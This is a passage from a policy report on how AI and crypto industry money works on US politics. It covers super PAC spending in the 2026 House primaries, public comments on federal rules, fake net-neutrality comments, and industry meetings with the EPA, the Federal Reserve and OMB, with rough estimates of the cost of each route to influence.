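Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former engineer at the data company Palantir, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. When he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the group had spent $1.1 million against him by mid-February and that Public First had responded with $450,000. By the June vote, spending had reached more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him.

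Other counts of the support for Bores are higher because they include smaller groups that also favour regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the figure at $19 million. The purchases listed in Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* range from $3,330 for a billboard on a truck to nearly $300,000 for one batch of digital ads. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

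Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had help from $10 million of former mayor Michael Bloomberg's money. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost. The winner, Lasher, also favours AI regulation, so the spending did not reduce the number of votes for it in the House. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Lasher could prove worse for the industry than Bores. According to an article reposted by Encode AI, an advocacy group, Ball thought it was not crazy to say that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and its candidate lost, but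 the winner still favours regulation.

### Why win rates mislead

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in Manhattan.

These records mainly show that the groups are good at picking likely winners. In a Texas district around Lubbock, Tom Sell won 40% of the first-round vote, more than double any rival's share. American Mission stayed out of that round, then spent about $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the run-off. Fox News reported that the network pledged a combined $1.5 million to three other Republicans, two of whom President Trump had already endorsed. Spending on candidates like these could add almost nothing to their chances of winning.

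Fairshake's record shows most clearly how safe bets can inflate a win rate. A spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. Molly White, who runs the Tech Influence Watch tracker, found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes. Small payments to certain winners may earn some goodwill, but they don't change who wins.

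Weighting win rates by money instead of races makes them somewhat more informative. White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI groups got the nominee they wanted in 80 of 88 primaries, or 91%, but only 72% of their $133.8 million was on the winning side. In competitive primaries alone, crypto groups put $30.8 million of their $48.5 million, or 64%, behind winners. That is still better than they did in November, but it doesn't measure their effect, because strong candidates attract money.

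Crypto and AI political spending is easy to confuse. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives fund both Fairshake, the crypto group, and Leading the Future, the AI group, according to *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* (Duong, 2026). Josh Vlasto helps to lead both, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. Reports of the general election often combined the two industries' results. Of the first twelve competitive races with a result, the side that crypto and AI groups favoured lost nine, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million on the losing side against $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

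Spending by AI-focused groups alone also went mostly to the losing side, though on a much smaller scale. The sums White lists for these groups in those twelve races total about $7.6 million on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side, including some primary spending. The largest loss was in South Carolina, where two groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Buckhout, one of the three March winners whom Axios had described as all but certain to reach Congress, lost in North Carolina. Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission had backed with $590,000, also conceded.

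These defeats are little evidence of whether money works in primaries. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most of the AI money in close races had gone to Republicans. Public First spent $857,000 on Republican Scott Singer in Florida and $960,000 on Republican Rhett Marques in Alabama, and both also lost. Late contact barely moves voters in general elections, so a few million dollars could not be expected to overcome a bad year for the party.

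Both networks seem to have understood this. Sledge calculated in late October that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

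### From a seat to a law

A nomination is several steps away from a change in the law. If American Mission's $747,000 raised Gober's chance of becoming the nominee by 5 to 30 percentage points, it paid about $2.5 million to $15 million per seat, which is cheap for a billion-dollar industry. If one friendly member adds one percentage point to the chance that a particular law passes, the price of that law is $250 million to $1.5 billion. Both ranges are guesses, but one point is a generous estimate for a newcomer. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White doubted that one junior member would have much effect on AI legislation in the next few years.

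The price rises further if the losing candidates would have voted the same way, and an open Republican primary in Texas may have no candidate who is hostile to AI companies. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the groups' strategy is to "elect kindred spirits", and that their effect on policy depends on which party has a majority and which committees the new members join.

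People who think the money buys laws usually point to crypto. Fairshake and its allies spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. This sequence suggests influence, but the same elections gave Republicans the presidency and both houses of Congress. Their leaders already favoured the industry, so the law might have passed anyway.

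New York's experience suggests that elections may not be the best place for industry to spend. The $8 million campaign against Bores in the 12th district changed no binding rules. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to accept weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which brought it closer to a California law. Leading the Future then supported the final version. These changes were made before anyone had voted in the 12th district, though it is unclear whether industry pressure caused them.

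### The deterrence argument

Leading the Future's spending could still be a bargain if it frightens politicians whom it never has to fight. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the groups are partly sending "a signal to other politicians". The argument needs four premises:

1. Members of Congress believe that an AI group's money could cost them their seats.
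2. They know which positions on AI would attract it.
3. For enough of them, that risk outweighs what they would gain by taking such a position.
4. Their caution lasts until Congress votes, and there are enough of them to change the result.

The November results made it much harder to believe in the money's power. When Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit. He ran again in 2026 and won, although crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop him. White thinks that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. AI groups have a shorter record. Through the end of June, CNBC lists Bores, a state legislator seeking an open seat, as the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, so the group had not shown that it could remove a sitting member. Public First spent $600,000 against a sitting member, Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost, but his district was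 close and it was a good year for Democrats.

Even a politician who doesn't think the money usually wins might keep quiet about AI if they care little about the issue, to avoid a two-point drop in their chance of re-election or just to avoid having to raise money to answer the ads. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers may be afraid of angering the industry because it will presumably spend again.

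Members can easily work out what triggers an attack, since election filings show which committee paid for each ad, even when the ad is about something else. But a member who writes an AI safety bill can expect money from Public First, another AI group, as well as attacks from Leading the Future. Bores received nearly twice as much as his industry opponents spent against him, which might encourage others to follow his example.

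Most politicians who have reacted publicly have not backed down. Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. In Utah, the state legislator Doug Fiefia had written an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. These examples are a biased sample, because a member who quietly shelved a bill after reading about Bores would go unreported. A fairer test would compare members who will face another primary with members who are retiring. If only the first group grew quieter on AI after the spending began, deterrence would be the likely reason.

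It is hard to say whether any caution will last. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, and its donors could easily give more. But a threat deters people less after it has publicly failed, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future spent about $24 million on primaries through the end of June. If the resulting fear raised its chance of getting a law it wanted by two percentage points, that would work out to roughly $1.2 billion per law gained. At ten points it would be roughly $240 million, close to Kang's estimate for lobbying Congress on an energy policy. Even if the fear carries over to several AI bills, deterrence has to work quite well for a primary campaign to be as cheap as ordinary lobbying.

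### Did the money draw attention to AI?

Culpepper's theory is that business loses power as public attention grows, so a highly visible campaign could hurt the people who paid for it. Several events fit this theory. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's money against her. On the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

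This evidence does not isolate the effect of the spending. Calvin works for a group that wants AI regulation, and Bores's rise also coincided with at least $15 million in support. Voters had other reasons to notice AI, including data centres near their homes, worries about jobs and the release of powerful new models. Most of the ads did not mention AI, so they are unlikely to have taught voters much about it. If the spending raised the issue's profile, it probably did so through news coverage of the spending.

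Voters also paid less attention to AI than the coverage suggests. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained more importance among voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Most voters therefore already leaned against the industry without caring very much, so extra publicity is a bigger risk to Leading the Future than to Public First, whose call for stronger safeguards is closer to their views. The $747,000 spent on Gober carried little of that risk because the ads did not mention AI and no rival network entered the race to make an issue of it.

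## Public comments on agency rules

Commenting on a proposed federal rule is free and does not require registering as a lobbyist or winning a seat on a committee. But the law requires agencies to answer arguments, and they do not count comments as votes, so a company that wants to change a rule usually pays lawyers, engineers and economists to write its comment.

### From proposal to final rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, most binding federal rules go through the same steps:

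1. An agency drafts a proposal, using a power that Congress has delegated to it. Companies can already meet officials at this stage.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a docket.
3. Anyone may send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov.
4. Officials sort the comments by the points they raise and decide whether to change the text.
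5. The agency publishes the final rule, along with its replies to the significant comments.
6. People or companies harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, and Congress can overturn it by a resolution that the president signs.

Agencies can skip the comment period for some rules, such as those on military affairs or their own staff, or when they find "good cause." They also often publish requests for information, which ask the public questions before any rule exists. The duty to answer comments does not apply to these requests.

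A comment is significant, roughly, if it would give the agency a reason to change the rule were it correct. Suppose 10,000 people send the same letter calling a rule too weak, and one company sends 60 pages with 40 objections. The agency can answer all the letters in one paragraph, but it has to address each of the company's significant objections, and a court can strike down the whole rule over one careless answer.

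Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, explain that judges generally hold agencies to account only for ignoring arguments based on technical expertise or on the balance of competing interests. People who describe how a rule would affect their town rarely write in those terms. In five energy and environmental rulemakings, Holm and Goodwin found that individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information. Organised groups sent very long comments, apparently to put as many points as possible on file for a later lawsuit, a practice Holm and Goodwin call "packing the record".

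Comments that an agency rejects can still help the commenter overturn the rule in court. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) describes a 2021 proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to make companies disclose more about buying back their own shares. The proposal drew 180 unique comments. The US Chamber of Commerce and others asked the SEC to weaken the requirements, but the SEC kept them largely unchanged in the final rule of 2023. The Chamber sued, and a federal appeals court held that the SEC had failed to respond properly to comments suggesting ways to measure the rule's effects. The court later threw out the entire rule.

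### Whose requests agencies adopt

To study influence on agency rules, researchers usually record what each commenter asked for, compare the proposed rule with the final one, and check whose requests match the changes. A match does not prove influence, because the agency might have made the same change without the comment.

In an early study published in 1998, the political scientist Marissa Martino Golden examined public comments on eleven rules from three agencies that deal with the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses sent most of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, but Golden found little evidence that agencies favoured businesses when revising the text.

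*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Contrary to Golden, it found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Golden's study covered only eleven rules, too few to detect a moderate bias, so this one deserves more weight.

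Public attention may explain why business succeeds on some rules but not others. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined forty rules and 1,444 interest group comments. She found that interest groups had less influence when Congress paid attention to a rule, but that the president's attention made no such difference. In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord studied a sample weighted towards contentious rules and found no link between business leadership of a coalition and its success. These results fit Culpepper's theory that business does best when few people are watching. But Judge-Lord's main analysis covered only 228 coalitions, too few to rule out a modest business advantage.

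*Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, by Daniel Carpenter and seven colleagues, compares organisations by wealth instead of sector. The researchers analysed more than 260,000 comments on rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on bank regulation, and identified lobbying by over 6,000 organisations. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful in shifting the content of the rules. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* quotes the researchers' conclusion that inequality in the process "runs much deeper than previously appreciated".

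Wealthy organisations probably influence agency rules mainly by submitting better comments. Kinnard's review of earlier studies concludes that agencies respond more to longer and more sophisticated comments, which rich organisations can afford to write. Kinnard also describes a study of financial rules in which the great majority of interest group comments offered information and did not threaten to involve Congress or the courts. Even if an agency adopts only good suggestions, it may never receive equally good ones from people who cannot pay a specialist.

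### Replies that change nothing

Some studies measure responsiveness by counting how often an agency cites comments in its final rule. This is easier than comparing texts but can be misleading. The political scientist Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

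Some commenters wanted the rule to stay as it was, so the two-thirds figure does not mean that commenters lost two thirds of the time. In the share buyback case, the SEC cited a letter from Senators Marco Rubio and Tammy Baldwin that supported the disclosure requirements, and then kept the requirements. Both senators got what they asked for, even though the citation came with no change to the rule.

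Love's finding also weakens Kinnard's own evidence. Kinnard studied how often the SEC cited comments from members of Congress between 2010 and 2022, and found that it cited longer comments more often but did not favour committee chairs or members of the majority party. Citations show which comments the SEC felt it had to discuss, but powerful members may still have had more effect on the text or made their wishes known in other ways.

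Commenters get small changes more easily than large ones. In *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests that only sought clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. Clearer wording could still be valuable to an AI company if it settles whether a duty covers a particular model.

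### Nonprofits that companies fund

A company can also strengthen its case by having apparently independent groups agree with it. Marianne Bertrand and four other economists investigated this in *Hall of Mirrors*, an article published in 2021. They combined federal rulemaking comments with records of the grants that companies' charitable foundations gave to nonprofits, and found three patterns:

- Shortly after receiving a grant, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor.
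- Its comments were closer in content to the donor's than those of other nonprofits commenting on the same rule.
- When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the donor's comment.

A company may simply give to groups that already agree with it, and the money may help them speak up, so the findings do not depend on anyone having sold an opinion. But officials who do not know about the grant may treat the nonprofit's comment as independent confirmation of the company's claims. The last pattern suggests that this can affect the agency's reasoning, although similar language in the discussion is weaker evidence than a change in the rule.

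Axcess Financial and other payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high interest, opposed a 2016 proposal to regulate their industry. According to Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure*, they submitted supportive notes from community organisations to which they had given money. Judge-Lord thinks it unlikely that members of those organisations would have commented otherwise.

### Comments on AI policy

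The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on written comments about AI. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms, got 208 results and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments.

The researchers excluded most of the comments from their analysis. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed files without readable text, supplementary attachments, and exact or near copies of other comments. Businesses wrote more of the remaining 2,664 comments than any other group.

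The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find every citation given as a link, footnote or reference list entry. They checked its output against about a hundred comments that people had marked up by hand. Around 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the hand-marked ones. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules, a second language model and manual checks.

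The researchers estimate that a comment twice as long as another cites about 2.4 times as many sources, so they compared commenters at equal length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets and between organisations. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that a business cited. Figures in italics could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources | Government documents |
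|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | *1.1* | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | *1.2* | *1.6* |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | *2.8* | 3.4 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A typical business comment cited about four sources, while a civil society comment of the same length cited about nine. Businesses mostly cited websites.

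Industry looks stronger once trade associations are included. These associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, and an agency can't safely ignore a well-supported legal objection. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with firms describing their experience and associations making the legal case. The civil society figure may also include groups that AI companies fund, since the study classified commenters by type of organisation and not by donor.

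Companies did not cite themselves more often than other commenters, although the researchers had expected them to, based on earlier work on the food industry. About half of business comments cited the organisation's own work, a share similar to that of other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, including civil society groups, universities, companies and trade associations, made 55% of all self-citations. Businesses relied more on preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. These made up 64% of their self-citations, compared with 38.5% for universities.

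These findings measure the supply of evidence, not its influence, because Tran and colleagues did not know how a commenter used each source, whether officials read it, or whether it changed anything. Many dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final text to compare with the comments. In a survey that the researchers mention, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This suggests that evidence helps, though citations are only one form of evidence.

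Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked for signs that governments had used the comments they received on AI. They compared a US request for comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download, an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, and a Colombian plan for adopting AI ethically. The United States received 326 comments, about one per million people, while Australia received 510 and Colombia 73. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in all three countries did little to seek a wide range of views and did not appear responsive to those they got.

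In these counts, industry did not outnumber everyone else. In the United States, individuals sent 74% of the comments. Firms and trade associations sent 39 comments, and nonprofits and research institutions sent 42. Of the 447 published Australian submissions, 136 came from firms and trade associations and 131 from nonprofits and research institutions. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the comments.

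Officials who do not visibly respond to the public may be responding to companies, or to nobody. Aaronson and Moreno's evidence does not show which. Australia also held live events with about 550 participants, but it released no details of who they were, so companies' share of the discussion at those events is unknown.

### Mass comments

Large companies rarely try to influence agency rules by generating large numbers of comments. For *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord collected more than 58 million comments on almost 45,000 rulemaking dockets from 2005 to 2020. *Public Pressure* traces campaigns by finding ten-word phrases that appeared in at least a hundred comments, after removing text copied from the proposed rule, and then identifying the organisation that supplied the wording. Most comments were part of an organised campaign.

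One hundred organisations generated 75% of the comments, and 87 of them usually worked in public interest coalitions. The top ten, nine of them environmental groups, accounted for 44%. In a sample that Judge-Lord and assistants read closely, public interest coalitions ran 183 campaigns averaging about 205,000 comments each, while private interest coalitions ran 61 averaging about 50,000. The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, commented on 399 rules but ran a mass campaign in its own name on three.

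Mass comment campaigns seem to achieve little. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord compared rules with and without them and scored each coalition's success from −2, when the final rule moved in the opposite direction from its request, to 2, when it got most of what it wanted. Groups use campaigns and technical comments together, so he counted both, which gave mass comments a fair chance of showing an effect. Public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about one point lower than those that did not. The strongest predictor of success was supporting the agency's proposal. Coalitions that did so scored about 1.5 points higher.

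Two EPA rules illustrate the result. Fifteen environmental groups that organised about 944,000 comments in favour of wider protection for rivers and wetlands scored 1. On an air pollution rule, a coalition of three environmental groups ran no campaign and also scored 1, although 129 businesses, trade associations and state regulators opposed it.

The negative relationship probably does not mean that mass comments backfire. Groups may launch campaigns even when they expect to lose, to attract members or prepare for the next fight. Agencies may also anticipate an outcry and soften a proposal before publishing it, which a comparison of proposed and final texts would miss. Campaigns might work indirectly by bringing in legislators. Judge-Lord writes in the summary that coalitions with more support in Congress did better, but in the model testing this, each additional member of Congress added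 less than 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Research on the EPA alone found a similar pattern. Judge-Lord reports that the political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 comment campaigns on 22 of the agency's rules. The EPA referred to technical comments more often than to form letters, and its changes more closely matched what the technical comments requested.

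### Fake comments

The best-documented industry attempt to sway an agency with a large number of comments concerned net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

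A group funded by the largest US broadband companies spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repeal. The group hired marketing firms, which were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards. Nearly all of them instead made up people's consent, in some cases using names and addresses they already had. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but reported that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in settlements.

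Fraud also took place on the other side, where a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. The fake comments probably did not cause this, since the commission's majority had proposed the repeal before the comment period began. The organisers hoped the number of comments would give the FCC's chairman political cover, so the $4.2 million was wasted if he did not need it.

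Language models make both fake and genuine comments easier to produce. They can write a different letter for every name on a list, and neither Judge-Lord's search for repeated phrases nor the duplicate check used by Tran and colleagues would detect letters with little wording in common. They can also help a small charity draft a technical comment that once required a law firm. This help with technical comments may matter more, because agencies have to answer arguments but can largely ignore repetition. It could also leave officials with far more arguments to answer.

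### What a comment can buy

A rough estimate of the cost per lasting outcome has to separate clarifications from changes of policy. Suppose a company spends $200,000 on a detailed comment, which raises its chance of getting a clarification it wants by 5 to 20 percentage points. If the clarification has a 60% to 90% chance of lasting five years, each lasting clarification costs between $1.1 million and $6.7 million. If the same comment adds only one point to the chance of changing a rule's main policy, and that change is as likely to last, it costs $22 million to $33 million. These inputs are guesses, but even the higher range is far below the hundreds of millions that a law might cost through primary elections.

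Changes of policy are also less likely to last than technical definitions. Judge-Lord notes that new administrations sometimes reopen a previous administration's docket, usually to reverse the earlier policy, and that many of the same organisations comment again on the opposite side. The FCC restored net neutrality in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the new rules in January 2025. A definition in a technical rule is less likely to attract a new government's attention, so a company that wins one may keep it for longer.

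AI companies have had few chances to obtain either outcome from federal agencies. A comment on a request for information can shape a report or guidance, but there is no binding text for it to change, and the company cannot go to court to force a reply. The prices above would apply once an agency proposed a binding AI rule.

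## Contact with agencies outside the comment docket

By the time an agency invites comments, its staff have usually chosen the basic design of the rule. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that banks earn on debit card payments reasonable, but left the method open. One economist suggested standards that the card networks could apply themselves, while merchants wanted a price ceiling close to zero. Fed staff surveyed 131 banks and proposed a ceiling of 12 cents per payment, the median cost in the survey. About 11,000 comments arrived, several governors questioned whether the Fed should set prices at all, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. The Fed kept the ceiling but raised it to about 21 cents.

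*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) uses this case to argue that staff have the most freedom early on, when companies that meet with them can talk directly to the people making the decision. The three staff members who led the work each attended more than half of the meetings held before the proposal, while Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, attended one.

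### Stages with no comment period

Officials make decisions about rules at several stages where the public has no right to comment beforehand.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff choose the rule's form and gather data, often from the companies it will cover | Often nothing, since agencies need not log early contacts |
| White House review | The president's budget office reads important draft rules and asks for changes | A log of meetings with outside groups, since 1993 |
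| Exemptions | Officials excuse particular companies or sites from a rule | Varies from case to case |
| Guidance | An agency explains how it reads or will enforce a rule | The finished text |
| Rules without prior comment | An agency uses a legal exception and issues a final rule at once | The finished rule, sometimes with a chance to comment afterwards |

In theory, companies should get the most influence for their money at these stages. A meeting costs little, so *c* is low. If no opponent attends, nobody disputes the company's figures or offers a rival design, so *p* is high. Outsiders who never learn what the company asked for cannot easily campaign to reverse it, which may raise *d*. But officials know when they have heard only one side and may discount what they heard. They also have to defend most rules later against comments and lawsuits. Studies of three US agencies or offices help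 test the theory, though none shows what officials would have done without the contact.

### Air pollution rules

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air emissions, each covering one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. EPA did not have to record contacts made before it proposed a rule, but it had logged many of them. Law students sorted the log entries by type, date and sender.

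Before each proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with EPA, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine for state regulators and 0.7 for public interest groups. The imbalance was smaller during the comment period, when industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4.

EPA initiated much of its contact with industry. Its formal requests for information led to another 86 exchanges per rule. The law required EPA to base its limits on the cleanest existing plants, and the companies that ran those plants knew the most about them. Some companies did much more than answer questions. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and explanation, which the company submitted before EPA had started its own. The official said it had "a tremendous impact", though people who do such work have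 an incentive to believe it matters.

Public interest groups put their effort into speeding up the rules. Courts set deadlines for 66 of the 90 rules, and Wagner and colleagues expect that these groups brought most or all of the lawsuits. The strategy made sense because factories' toxic emissions had been almost unregulated, but a hurried agency may rely even more on industry for data. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the rules, so the rulemaking is a good example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

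This evidence shows that industry participated, but its influence is harder to establish. Industry became involved before EPA had written a first draft, so there is no earlier text to compare with the proposal. EPA may also have proposed stricter limits than it wanted because it expected companies to push back. Wagner and colleagues could measure only the changes made after the proposal. Of the significant ones, 83% weakened the rule. They assumed that industry had asked for the weaker terms, and their coders often disagreed on some categories.

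Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that courts reviewed only 8% of these rules, so whatever companies gained early rarely came before a judge. EPA revised 63 of the 90 after finishing them, mostly without a new comment period, so a company that stayed in contact with the agency could also seek changes later.

### Meetings at the Federal Reserve

Without a rule's first draft, researchers can still use share prices to estimate whether the rule favored a company. When an agency announces a rule that is better for a company than investors expected, the company's shares should rise almost at once. Libgober used this method to study the Fed's rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. After the financial crisis, the Fed had told its staff to log every meeting about these rules, which gave Libgober 904 records. The study tracked share prices around the announcements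 of 52 proposed and 37 final rules. It compared companies that had lobbied with their most similar competitors that had not, matching them on features such as market value, political spending and the number of lawyers in senior posts.

In the three hours after the Fed proposed a rule, companies that had met with its staff beforehand gained, in total, $1.5 billion to $5 billion more in market value than they would have if their shares had moved like those of their closest competitors. Companies that sent comments did no better than their closest competitors when the Fed announced the final rule.

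Libgober calls the claim that the meetings caused the gains plausible but more speculative. Companies may ask for meetings about the rules that matter most to them. Some of the matches were loose, such as the pairing of Spain's Santander with Australia's Westpac. Share prices also rose for competitors that did not attend meetings, so part of the gain came from proposals that pleased investors in general.

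However, companies would have recovered the cost of the meetings even if the meetings had only a small effect. Listed companies attended 614 meetings while the Fed was drafting rules. If each cost $50,000 in lawyers' and executives' time, which is a high guess, the total was about $31 million. The companies would have recovered that amount if the meetings caused 2% of the lower estimate of the gap.

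### White House review

Most agencies must send important draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before publishing them. OMB can hold up a rule, and agencies usually make the changes it suggests. OMB officials meet with any group that asks to discuss a rule under review.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied OMB on only 126 of them, or about 8%. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text changed between the draft an agency sent to OMB and the rule it published. The agency had already dealt with the public comments before sending the draft, so the comments could not explain the changes.

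Rules changed more when groups lobbied. They were also more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee argue that officials respond more readily when everyone they hear from agrees, because the message is clear and a change offends none of the groups that lobbied. These results come closest to a direct test of whether groups gain influence more easily when their opponents are absent.

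Drug industry groups met OMB about a rule that would have ended the use of certain propellants in asthma inhalers, and one of them asked for more time for a widely used drug. The final rule gave that drug another year, and no public interest group had lobbied. In another case, the union for judges who hear Social Security appeals seems to have succeeded. It met OMB, and the final rule dropped a minimum number of cases that judges would have had to process each year.

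The software measured how much text changed, not whether the changes favoured the lobbyists. The statistical model adjusted for many reasons why a rule might attract lobbying, but it could not account for private hints that OMB already wanted changes. In a summary of the research for general readers, Haeder (2015) urged scholars and judges to look beyond the comment period to OMB review.

### What early contact might cost

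Suppose a company spends $500,000 on data, lawyers and meetings while agency staff are drafting a rule, and this raises the chance that they choose its preferred design by 5 to 15 percentage points. If that design has a 60% to 90% chance of lasting five years, the cost works out to about $3.7 million to $17 million per lasting outcome. Based on similar guesses, changing a rule's main policy through written comments would cost $22 million to $33 million.

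Early contact therefore looks cheaper than a written comment for changing a rule's basic design, but this depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If it added three percentage points instead of five, the two cost ranges would overlap. For small clarifications, a written comment may be just as cost-effective.

### Rules issued without prior comment

Under the "good cause" exception, an agency can skip the comment period when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Other exceptions cover matters such as foreign affairs and government grants. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects, in which case the agency is supposed to withdraw it and start over with a proposed rule.

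*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined rules with a large economic impact from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 rules, or about 11%, without a prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. The pandemic prompted 55 of the 128 rules. In other years, agencies issued between two and ten such rules a year.

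The second Trump administration has often skipped the normal notice and comment process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025) covers six agencies that deal with science, health, energy and transport. Between 20 January and 31 July 2025 they issued 591 final rules, 182 of them (31%) without it. The agencies accepted no comments on more than half of the 182, and gave no reason for skipping the process in a quarter of cases. The Department of Transportation issued 83 of the 182.

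The 11% and 31% figures were calculated differently, so they don't show that the practice nearly tripled. GAO counted only rules with a large economic impact. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the administration's approach, also counted smaller rules and included delays to rules that had not yet taken effect. A fair comparison would apply one method to both periods.

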